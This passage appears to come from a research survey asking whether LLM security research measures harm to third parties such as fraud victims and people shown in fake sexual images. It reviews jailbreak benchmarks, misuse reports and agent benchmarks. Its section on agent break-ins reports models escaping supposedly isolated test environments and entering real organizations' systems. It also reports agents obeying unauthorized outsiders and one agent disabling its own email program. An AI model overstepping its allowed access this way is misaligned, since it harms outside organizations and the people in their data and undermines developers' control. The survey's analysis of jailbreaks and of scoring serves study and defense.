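The AdvBench row uses *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), which sorted 170 of the instructions by hand into JailbreakBench's categories. Those 170 may not represent all 520. The HarmBench row combines the 100 copyright requests with category totals from *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) for the other 300.

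The third-party column includes hacking, fraud, disinformation, harassment, invasions of privacy and copyright. Physical and economic harm could fall on the user or on others. So could harm from HarmBench's chemical and biological weapons category, because it also covers illegal drugs. The only category assigned entirely to users is JailbreakBench's "expert advice", meaning tailored legal, economic or medical advice. The last column contains sexual content, HarmBench's "general harm" and seven AdvBench items with no reported category. Some of the sexual content has victims, since JailbreakBench's category includes child sexual abuse material.

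At least 60% of the items in each row therefore concern third parties. Leaving out copyright lowers HarmBench's estimated share from 81% to 74% (222 of 300). LLM companies face lawsuits over copyright, so developers also have a direct stake in it. Of all the categories, copyright is the one where the score comes closest to measuring a third party's loss, because an attempt succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text.

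But the requests don't represent all third parties equally. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted the requests in ten earlier datasets and found too many about breaking into computers, fraud, sexual content and stereotypes. It found too few about self-harm, which is the clearest harm to users, and about violations involving personal data, which harm the people whose information is exposed.

Research on harmful content more broadly is also uneven. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies and found that most dealt with toxic language, while online harassment received less attention. Its search terms mainly described hateful and abusive content, so it can't show how much research exists on fraud or hacking.

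An overall success rate can hide differences between types of request. In one test in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, a model complied with 35% of HarmBench's requests overall, but with 72% of those on misinformation, 43% of those on cybercrime and 4% of those on harassment. The same model would have looked safer on a benchmark with a larger share of harassment requests.

Sorting whole categories also assumes that each request belongs in its category. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another set of 160 questions, written to violate the policies of five large providers. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten questions about political activities and clearly allowed answering two. They considered the other seven borderline. Another question in the set asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering it harms nobody and doesn't break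 a reasonable reading of the rules, but the answer still counts as a success in the experiment.

### Where benchmarks agree

These tests often start from companies' usage policies, but that doesn't guarantee similar results. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five benchmarks that all take their categories from major providers' policies. They gave each benchmark's requests to 13 open models and scored every reply by the rules of all five.

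Overall, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the requests, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because they tested few models. One benchmark's own scorer flagged about 97% of the replies to its requests as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer flagged about 12% of the same replies. JailbreakBench's rules require specific harmful details, whereas the other benchmark's rules count almost any answer as unsafe.

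They also checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order within each category of harm. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, they calculated how closely each category's rankings matched those for other categories in the same benchmark. A category that measures something distinct should have a higher correlation in the first column than in the second.

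| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten categories Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested passed, all narrowly: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

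Benchmarks probably agree more on fraud than on privacy because help with a scam is easier to recognize than the point where a discussion of privacy becomes harmful. For instance, some scorers penalize an explanation of how a data breach can expose people, while others penalize only practical instructions.

This agreement is a poor indicator of whether a request has a victim. Adult content has the highest correlation, although many requests for it may harm nobody. Privacy and harassment usually have an identifiable victim but have two of the three lowest correlations. Benchmarks are fairly consistent about which models comply with fraud requests, but for privacy requests the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

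### The case that jailbreak research protects the public

Most of the requests describe crimes or other harm against third parties, and companies forbid them in large part to prevent that harm. If a chatbot refuses to help with a fraud, there may never be a victim to observe, and waiting for one would be unethical. Jailbreak research can protect third parties without observing victims, just as testing fire doors protects people even though nobody stands behind the doors during the test.

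Mazeika and colleagues also tried to include requests where a refusal would make a difference. They wrote 100 that come with detailed background information, so that a search engine would be of little use. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several collections, and found them for half of the AdvBench requests but for none of the HarmBench requests with background information.

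On this view, developers appear in the experiments because they are the ones who can act. The people they protect are the potential victims.

### The case that it protects company rules

The same Google test supports the opposite conclusion for AdvBench. If a criminal can find the answer in a few minutes, a refusal enforces the company's rule but does little to protect the victim. Chao and colleagues similarly defend publishing successful jailbreaks by noting that most of the information they try to elicit is available through search engines. That makes publication less dangerous, but it also makes the jailbreaks weaker evidence of harm.

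Some of the scoring rules also measure compliance with company policy better than they measure harm. In HarmBench, a request for malicious software can count as a success even if the resulting code doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities, which helps developers test the safeguards. But the owner of the targeted computer is harmed only if the code works.

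They also kept some requests that a search engine could answer, because developers may care about them anyway. Embarrassment, lawsuits and pressure from regulators give a company reasons to care even when there is no victim. Jailbreak papers can therefore be valuable to developers even when the papers have little effect on crime.

Both arguments depend on what a refusal prevents. A high attack success rate is evidence of danger to the public only to the extent that a model's compliance helps people do harm they otherwise couldn't.

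### Does compliance help wrongdoers?

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, came closer than most researchers to measuring how a jailbreak affects its victims. They tested whether six leading models would write scam messages aimed at older people. They then sent emails written by jailbroken models to 108 older volunteers, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Twelve (11%) clicked a link, which led to a page explaining the study.

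A click is much closer to a victim's loss than a chatbot's reply is, though nobody lost money. The volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study. No comparison group received scam emails written by people, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models made the fraud more effective.

The results also suggest that compliance does not reliably predict harm. DeepSeek's model was one of the four that complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the test's categories, but none of its 40 emails led to a click, compared with eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

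Studies in biology have measured "uplift", meaning how much better people perform with an LLM than without one. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

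*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a less alarming result from a randomized trial in which novices carried out biological tasks in a physical laboratory. LLMs helped them start tasks and get further, but didn't increase the share who finished. The paper suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how useful LLMs are to untrained people. The trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

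Together, the two studies suggest that LLM assistance can help a novice without being enough to complete a difficult physical task. They don't establish what a refusal prevents, because they compared people with and without LLMs, not the same model with and without its safeguards. The participants also weren't criminals, and a determined criminal might put in more effort or have more expertise.

A direct test would give the same task to three groups, one with only a search engine, one with a model with working safeguards, and one with the same model without them. The difference in success between the last two groups would show how much harm the safeguards prevent. For fraud, researchers could use harmless messages and consenting volunteers, as Heiding and Lermen did. For weapons, they would need a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

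Researchers could also change the score. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely a model's advice is to harm a particular user, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 7 (virtually certain). For example, advice to take on a large debt might be reasonable for one user but ruinous for another with no income. A similar scale for third parties would be harder to apply, because people who request a scam letter seldom say who will receive it.

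### Attack and defense papers on jailbreaks

Zhang's count of attack and defense papers includes three surveys on jailbreaks, as well as the SoK paper on guardrails (safeguards against jailbreaks).

| Source of the citations | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak survey, 2024 | 53 | 30 | 1.77 |
| Survey of jailbreaks of leading chatbots, 2026 | 25 | 31 | 0.81 |
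| Survey of jailbreak attacks, defenses and evaluation, 2026 | 41 | 8 | 5.13 |
| SoK paper on guardrails, 2025 | 35 | 58 | 0.60 |

The two 2026 surveys cover similar subjects but report opposite results, so these figures don't establish whether jailbreak research favors attacks or defenses. Adding the rows together wouldn't help, for the same reasons as with the surveys on copied models.

The share of defense papers that concern third parties depends heavily on how jailbreak papers are classified. The two SoK papers on LLMs in Zhang's count cite 66 defense papers, 58 in the one on guardrails and eight in the one on membership inference. Most of the 66 concern third parties if the 58 protect the people named in jailbreak requests. If the 58 protect developers' rules instead, only the eight on membership inference concern third parties, namely the people in the data.

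## Fraud, sexual images and agent break-ins: harm to people who never used the system

A jailbreak experiment ends when the model replies. Any harm the reply later causes shows up elsewhere, in police complaints, victim surveys and AI companies' misuse reports. These records cover people who lose money to scams, people shown in sexual images without their consent, and organizations whose computers are broken into by someone else's agent. These victims may never have used an LLM, so avoiding LLMs would not protect them.

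### Fraud and impersonation

In its report on 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land. They made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. Businesses lost about $30 million to criminals posing as executives or other colleagues. Victims lost $19 million to romance scams and just over $5 million to scams that used a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. Their losses averaged about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for the remaining complaints.

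The center counts a complaint as AI-related only if the person who files it mentions AI. Many victims don't realize that AI may have been involved, so SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as a floor. But actual losses to scams that used AI could also be lower, because the figures don't separate those scams from ones that only offered AI as bait. Somebody who put savings into a fake "AI trading" scheme would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if people wrote every message.

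Building on FBI data, the Consumer Federation of America estimated Americans' total losses to online scams and crimes, including unreported losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarizes the results.

| Type of loss in 2025 | Reported to the FBI | Estimated true loss | Estimate divided by reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online scams and crimes | $20.9 billion | $148.2 billion | 7.1 |
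| Involving cryptocurrency | $11.4 billion | $80.7 billion | 7.1 |
| AI-enabled fraud | $0.89 billion | $6.3 billion | 7.1 |

The ratio is the same in every row, so the federation seems to have multiplied all the FBI's figures by one number. Multiplying can correct for people who never report a crime, but not for people who report one without knowing that AI played a part. The $6.3 billion therefore adds little to what the FBI's count already shows about AI. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, mentions much higher estimates of total losses, upwards of $500 billion a year.

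AI companies can see what criminals type into a model but seldom what the victims lose, while the police have the opposite problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI couldn't verify those losses and doesn't know the total.

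Some of the people using those accounts may have been victims too. The accounts contained records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't establish any individual's circumstances, but says the activity is consistent with public reporting on forced labor in scam compounds. A person forced to run scams is a chatbot user, the attacker in the usual threat model, and a victim of the people who run the compound.

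### What fraud research measures

Heiding and Lermen counted how many older volunteers clicked a link in a scam email, and few jailbreak studies have come closer to studying fraud victims. But most reported AI-related losses come from investment fraud, in which SecureWorld says criminals build trust over weeks or months. OpenAI divides the scams it sees into three stages, which are first contact, emotional pressure and the extraction of money. A click belongs to the first stage, and a person who clicks may still refuse to pay.

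Other experiments test whether people can recognize AI-generated content, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review several in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In one, people who had a five-minute text conversation with GPT-4o took it for a human 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Unlike jailbreak tests, these experiments include potential victims as participants. But they measure belief rather than loss, and someone who believes the voice on the phone might still call back before sending money.

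Fraud also depends on much more than the text. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that targeted social media advertisements appear to have been a major reason people engaged with one dating scam. If so, the platform that sold the advertisements could have protected the victims at least as well as a chatbot that refused to write the messages.

The remedies with the clearest results don't involve the model. PPC Land reports that in 2025 an FBI team working with banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to move in the cases it handled. Another FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. It referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention, apparently the total since it began in 2024. Victims who look for help on their own can easily lose more money to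 fake recovery firms, which promise to get stolen money back and took $1.4 billion from people in 2025.

Financial totals also leave out what happens to victims afterwards. One man in Fortune's story lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

None of these sources shows how much less victims would have lost if a model had refused to help. Police who record a loss usually don't know which model the scammer used, and the developer that holds the conversations doesn't know about the loss. If police and developers matched complaints to banned accounts while protecting victims' privacy, researchers could check whether losses fell after a ban or whether the scammers just moved to another model.

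### Sexual images and harassment

People who make fake sexual images of others without their consent mainly use image generators, not LLMs. The subject still overlaps with LLM security because general-purpose products such as ChatGPT now also produce images.

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The survey is better evidence of prevalence than the fraud complaints because it didn't depend on victims going to the police, but people can report only the images they know about. In another survey, 15% of UK adults said they had seen deepfake pornography (realistic fake images or videos of real people). The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls, and most "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, explicitly target women. Schools have reported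 pupils using these apps on classmates.

Jailbreak benchmarks also contain requests for sexual content, but they mix harmless requests with ones that have victims. A developer might therefore lower its score by stopping its model from writing erotic fiction, without protecting people whose photographs are used to make sexual images.

Helping people spot fakes, the usual defense against fraud, also works less well against fake sexual images. A scam fails if the target realizes the voice on the phone is artificial, but a fake image can humiliate the person in it even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Bengio and colleagues therefore say detection can't fully address the harm. They find two measures that developers control more promising: filtering sexual content out of a model's training data and limiting who can use the most capable tools.

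Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, is more pessimistic. Sophisticated users can run open models without any safeguards, and existing models can already make realistic explicit images of real people. Rescorla concludes that society has to manage the risk from those models by dealing with the effects of misuse, not by preventing it. That is also hard, because the images spread through ordinary channels and even detection of child sexual abuse material is imperfect. Tracing an image to its maker is difficult too, especially if they used an open model.

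Research on these victims also appears outside security conferences, so a shortage of papers there wouldn't prove that researchers have neglected them. The ten-country survey appeared at CHI, the human-computer interaction conference that the ten-year count of privacy papers left out. Bengio and colleagues also use public polls, research on abuse by intimate partners, and a study of 17 American educators. A count of attack and defense papers would probably miss all of this work, because none of it is mainly about breaking or protecting a system.

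Work in other fields fills only part of the gap. A survey can measure how many people say this has happened to them and what they think should be done, but it can't identify which safeguard would have prevented it. An experiment can show that a safeguard makes a model refuse more often without showing that fewer people end up in fake images. To connect the two, researchers would have to track the number of new victims as developers and platforms change their rules, and find out whether victims manage to get images removed. The prevalence data aren't good enough for that yet. Bengio and colleagues report little expert consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how common AI-generated child sexual abuse material is in schools.

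Evidence on harassment that relies on text or software comes mostly from individual cases. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* notes a state-linked harassment effort in OpenAI's February 2026 misuse report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several surveillance projects, the largest of them in Mali. There, someone who was probably a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can produce a file on any phone number, and this person had the warrant requirement removed.

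People in Mali could avoid this system only by giving up their phones. Anthropic banned the consultant's account for breaking its rules, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban didn't switch it off. Anthropic had no way to protect the people whose calls the system records.

A case in Iran shows that a refusal rate may be a poor measure of the outcome. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a group building spying tools aimed at people inside the country. Its safeguards were less consistent on the group's other requests, and the group still got its tools. Anthropic found that the group used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live operations, so it is unclear whether anyone became a victim.

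### Break-ins by agents under test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations.

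The prompts had described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected. TechSpot gives the fullest description of the harm to one of these outside organizations, reporting that Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. If those rows described customers, the break-in affected people even further removed from the test than the organization.

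In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September Anthropic added a fourth incident to its own three. Its first search had missed this incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

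The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six of 141,006 test runs, or about four in every 100,000. A failure rate that low would be a near-perfect result on a benchmark, but three organizations' systems were still broken into.

Outside organizations are better placed than scam victims or people in fake images, because they can defend their own systems. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, argues that the basic security practices of the past thirty years still decide the outcome. But the organizations depended on the developers to explain what had happened. Anthropic found its incidents by reading its own transcripts, and it didn't find the January break-in until August.

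### Tracing an agent to its owner

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two companies investigated separately, and the source became clear only when their investigations connected. The paper says the same problem affects many other victims. Someone who receives messages from a romance-scam agent sees only the invented persona. The company that hosts the underlying model has a record of the account but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm.

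In their solution, an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team acts for the victim. It puts something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference code in a reply to the agent's message. The agent passes the code to its model along with everything else it reads. The authority then gives the code and a narrow time window to the company that hosts the model. The company searches its logs for the code and finds the account running the agent.

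A careful criminal could remove an obvious code, so Chocron and colleagues also designed markers based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. An agent that ignores those features loses information it needs for its task. In their tests, the simple codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the markers based on meaning withstood attempts at evasion.

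This is one of the few defenses that start from the victim's side, but the victim can't use it alone. It works only for agents that use a model hosted by a company with logs, so it couldn't trace the surveillance system in Mali, which runs on local models. The authority also has to reach the agent while it is active, so the method is little help to an organization that learns of a break-in months later. It also depends on the hosting company handling the request faithfully. In the break-ins, the company that hosted the model was also running the test, so it would have been searching its logs for evidence against itself.

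Chocron and colleagues measure whether the search finds the right session. A correct match lets the company warn, restrict or suspend the account, and could give investigators a starting point. A different study would have to measure whether these steps come soon enough to prevent further harm and whether the victim gets any compensation.

### Outsiders as a danger to the agent

Research on agents often includes people other than the owner, but mainly as people who might mislead the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. They define the owner as the person who sets up and controls an agent, and a "non-owner" as anyone else who interacts with it. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed non-owners without authorization,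 disclosed sensitive information and wasted resources, which are mostly harms to the owner.

Outsiders are victims in some cases, such as when agents passed libelous claims to one another. In another case, an agent that was supposed to protect a secret disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. The owner lost the program, and the person with the secret may have gained nothing. The study also records good behavior, including a refusal to help with a forged email.

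Case studies like these prove that a failure can happen but don't measure how often it does. The setting also limits what they can show about outsiders. Shapira and colleagues responsibly kept the agents in an isolated environment and recruited the people who interacted with them. Those people had agreed to take part, unlike a stranger who receives an agent's messages.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 agent tasks in simulated apps and added four hazards, such as a message from a friend who asks for something the user doesn't want. With all four present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The "hidden cost" in the title is therefore harm to the user, and the friend is one of its causes.

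Two of their measures come closer to measuring harm to others. One records whether the agent changes anything in an app that the task didn't require, and the other records irreversible effects outside the task. A model can complete the task and still fail on both, which an ordinary success rate would hide. But neither measure distinguishes effects on the user, whose own accounts fill most of the simulated world, from effects on other people. The first measure also excludes reading and logging in, so it would not count an agent opening a stranger's database and changing nothing, even though that access may be all the harm the stranger suffers.

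A benchmark that measures harm to outsiders would need simulated people and organizations with interests of their own, such as a shop whose website slows down under an agent's requests or a person who has asked an agent to stop writing to them. It would score what happens to them even when the user is satisfied. It would also have to count what they spend on prevention, since a small business that pays for extra security because of other people's agents has lost money even if no agent ever breaks in.

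### Why incident counts and paper counts don't match up

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who was looking, so comparing these records with the counts of papers does not reliably show whether one kind of victim gets too little research. The FBI's figure relies on victims to recognize AI. Anthropic says its misuse report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Anthropic searched for break-ins after OpenAI had disclosed one, and a more careful search might have found the January incident sooner. Bengio and colleagues show that reported incidents of harmful AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021 in a database kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, but some of that rise could come from greater attention.

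Incidents also differ in how much harm they do. One fraud complaint may represent a loss of $500 or $500,000. The surveillance system in Mali would be a single entry in an incident database, and so would a break-in that exposed a few hundred rows of data. Researchers can't use money as a common unit, because nobody can convert a fake sexual image of a child into a sum comparable to stolen savings.

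AI's contribution to the harm is also hard to measure. Criminals ran romance scams long before chatbots existed, so AI caused only part of the $893 million in losses. In its report, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to each operation by looking at speed, scale and depth. Its investigators know what the attacker did with Claude, but they have no comparison with the same attacker working without it.

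How many papers a subject deserves depends on the size of the harm and on how much of it research could help prevent. Suppose one kind of fraud costs $1 billion a year and better model safeguards could prevent 1% of it, while another harm costs $100 million a year and the safeguards could prevent 30%. They would save $10 million a year on the fraud and $30 million on the smaller harm.

If Rescorla is right about open models, safeguards inside the model will do little to stop determined criminals, and the most useful work on fraud may concern banks, phone networks and advertising. Few people would call that LLM security, so a small number of LLM papers on fraud victims could be a sensible division of labor. But many criminals still use hosted models. Chocron and colleagues point out that these are easy to get and more capable, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep finding scammers among their customers.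 In those cases the developer has evidence that banks and police lack, and people who study LLMs would have to do the research on how to use it to help victims.

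## Whether available benchmarks explain the split

Available benchmarks may explain part of how LLM security papers divide among the four groups, because a harm is easier to study if it already has a benchmark. A researcher who studies jailbreaks can download several hundred harmful requests and a program that scores the replies, while one who studies what scams cost their victims has to recruit volunteers or get records from the police.

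A benchmark could also make a paper easier to publish. Reviewers can compare the paper's score with earlier ones, while authors who invent a new measure of harm have to defend the measure as well as the result. If these advantages matter much, papers should cluster on a few benchmarks, research on a harm should grow faster once that harm has a benchmark, and few papers should study harms without one.

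### Few test sets, many papers

In their survey of harmful content, Zhang and colleagues say that jailbreak research has settled on shared tests such as AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 37 prominent jailbreak papers and identified six question sets that several studies had used.

AdvBench still seems to be the most popular of the three. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of one family of attacks, lists nine papers that use it as a main test set, compared with three for HarmBench and two for JailbreakBench. These numbers are small, but *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a jailbreak paper from November, uses 50 AdvBench requests for its main comparisons because they remain the most common benchmark in similar earlier work.

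Researchers' wish to compare results with earlier papers explains AdvBench's popularity better than its quality does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that several dozen of AdvBench's requests amount to asking how to build a bomb, and that another asks for a music video, which a text model can't make.

Newer test sets also reuse material from older ones. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving LLM safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Harms that happened to be included in early datasets can therefore keep reappearing in later tests.

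Röttger and colleagues also checked which datasets companies use. The announcements and technical reports for 29 leading models, as of July 2024, gave results on only 14 of the 144 datasets. The most popular, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was used for eight models. Companies may cluster on a few datasets less than these counts suggest, because some of the 144 didn't exist yet when the models came out. Thirteen of the releases reported no safety results, and 11 of the other 16 relied at least partly on private data. Four of the five most popular datasets concern falsehoods, social bias or toxic text, so these figures are weak evidence about research on attacks.

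Even when papers use the same requests, their scores aren't comparable, because they judge the replies differently. Huang, Wang and colleagues scored replies against a list of specific details that would help an attacker. Some jailbreak methods had achieved published success rates above 90% on existing benchmarks, but with this scoring the best of the ten methods they tested reached only about 30%.

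Researchers who reuse AdvBench and its usual score also reproduce the mismatch between the victim they name and the loss they measure. Benchmarks could therefore help explain why that mismatch is so common in jailbreak papers, even if they had no effect on how many people study jailbreaks.

### Growth after a benchmark appears

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected papers on three topics from the release of ChatGPT to November 2024. One topic is hallucination, a model's tendency to state false or made-up things. Dividing the paper's counts gives the last column.

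| Topic | Benchmark papers | Other papers | Other papers per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 246 | 20.5 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 103 | 7.9 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 33 | 5.5 |

Jailbreaks and hallucination had almost the same number of benchmarks, but jailbreaks had more than twice as many other papers, so the number of benchmarks alone doesn't explain the difference. This is only weak evidence against the benchmark explanation, because one popular benchmark may be enough to attract researchers to a topic, and because the other papers came from four GitHub reading lists whose maintainers may have been particularly interested in jailbreaks.

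Chu and colleagues found better support for the idea that researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to use. They spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code, and only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes. The benchmarks that ran unchanged were cited significantly more often than benchmarks with no available code, while benchmarks that needed repairs were not. But citations also rose with the prominence of a benchmark's authors, and a paper can cite a benchmark without using it. Benchmark papers as a group did not have a significantly higher citation rate than other papers on the same topics.

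Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, cover a longer period. They work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and so has an interest in finding gaps. They used an LLM to extract attacks from 932 papers published between early 2023 and early 2026, then grouped the attacks by goal. Attacks meant to get around a model's safety rules fell from 92% of the distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while those meant to hijack systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%.

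InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which both test this kind of hijacking, appeared in 2024, so the timing fits the benchmark explanation. It also fits a simpler explanation, that companies released many more agents in those years and gave attackers more to hijack. The combined share of the two remaining goals, stealing information and disrupting a service, must have grown from about 3% to 10%. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover some information theft, but none of the six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined covers disruption.

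### Harms studied without a standard benchmark

An attacker can make a model do so much work that the service slows down for users or the deployer gets a large bill. Iyer and colleagues found such attacks in 49 papers, compared with 192 for prompt injection and 712 for jailbreaks. (A paper that mentions several kinds of attack counts under each.) One would expect a low count for a harm without a benchmark.

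But if researchers needed a benchmark before they could start, we would also expect fewer than 49 papers. In one, the attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens while they reasoned, and another attack made responses 100 times slower. Tokens and seconds are easy to count, so these researchers could produce convincing measurements without a benchmark. The supposed lack of a benchmark may also reflect which six benchmarks Iyer and colleagues chose, since they cite BenchOverflow, a 2026 paper on measuring excessive output. Their collection of papers is also incomplete, containing only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey.

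Research on copied models is a clearer case against the benchmark explanation. Researchers had published dozens of attacks and defenses years before Liu, Zhao and colleagues released their benchmark for LLMs in 2026. They didn't have to wait for it because they could give the copy the same tests of ability that everyone uses for ordinary models. Membership inference needs little more than a list of which records were in the training data. It too has attracted dozens of attack papers, although none of the six benchmarks covers it. (Researchers on that topic may share other test sets.)

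These cases suggest that whether a harm gets studied depends more on having a convincing score that is easy to obtain than on having a dedicated security benchmark. Harm to developers has such a score, as do some harms to deployers and to people in the training data, but a defrauded stranger's loss does not.

A topic's share of research can also shrink even when it has many benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues classed 33 of the 144 datasets as tests of social bias, which was also the main subject of the earliest ones. But Kostikova and colleagues found that social bias makes up a shrinking share of papers on LLM limitations, because researchers took up other subjects faster.

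Harassment gets less attention than slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which Zhang and colleagues describe as "easier to label and benchmark". That supports the benchmark explanation, but HarmBench has a category for harassment, which makes this case harder to interpret. HarmBench's requests can test whether a model will write one abusive message, but not what happens to someone who receives hundreds, which is closer to what victims describe.

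### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and sorts them by how much their designers knew in advance. It classifies 170 (81%) as testing only known risks with triggers chosen beforehand, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, and only seven look beyond expected risks. Yu and colleagues say the exact counts should be treated as indicative.

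The 81% figure doesn't show who is harmed, since a known risk can harm any of the four groups. Two of their other figures are more useful. About 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring, which doesn't measure the size of a loss. And 68% test single exchanges, although investment scammers may work on a victim for months.

Harm to people around a user can also build up slowly. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who talked to flattering chatbots became more certain they were right and less willing to settle conflicts with others. This could hurt a user's sister who never used the chatbot, even though no single reply would look harmful. Most security researchers would leave this case to other fields because it has no attacker, but those fields would also miss the harm if they tested only single replies.

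Yu and colleagues also show how much information beyond a benchmark score is needed to estimate a loss. They started from HarmBench's copyright requests, on which GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time. They then assumed that about 1% of queries are relevant attempts, that about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that damages average about $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $14,000 a year, which they present only as an order of magnitude. This estimate covers only the platform's legal bill, and estimating what writers and musicians lose would require a different calculation.

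### Why agent benchmarks rarely score harm to outsiders

Agents can act on outsiders directly and harm them, but only one of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* uses live systems. They classed 34 as sandboxed, meaning that the agent works in an isolated environment. Another four run real tools inside sealed containers, and one has an LLM imitate the tools' responses. Twenty-eight of the 40 score the agent with fixed rules, such as checking whether a file still exists.

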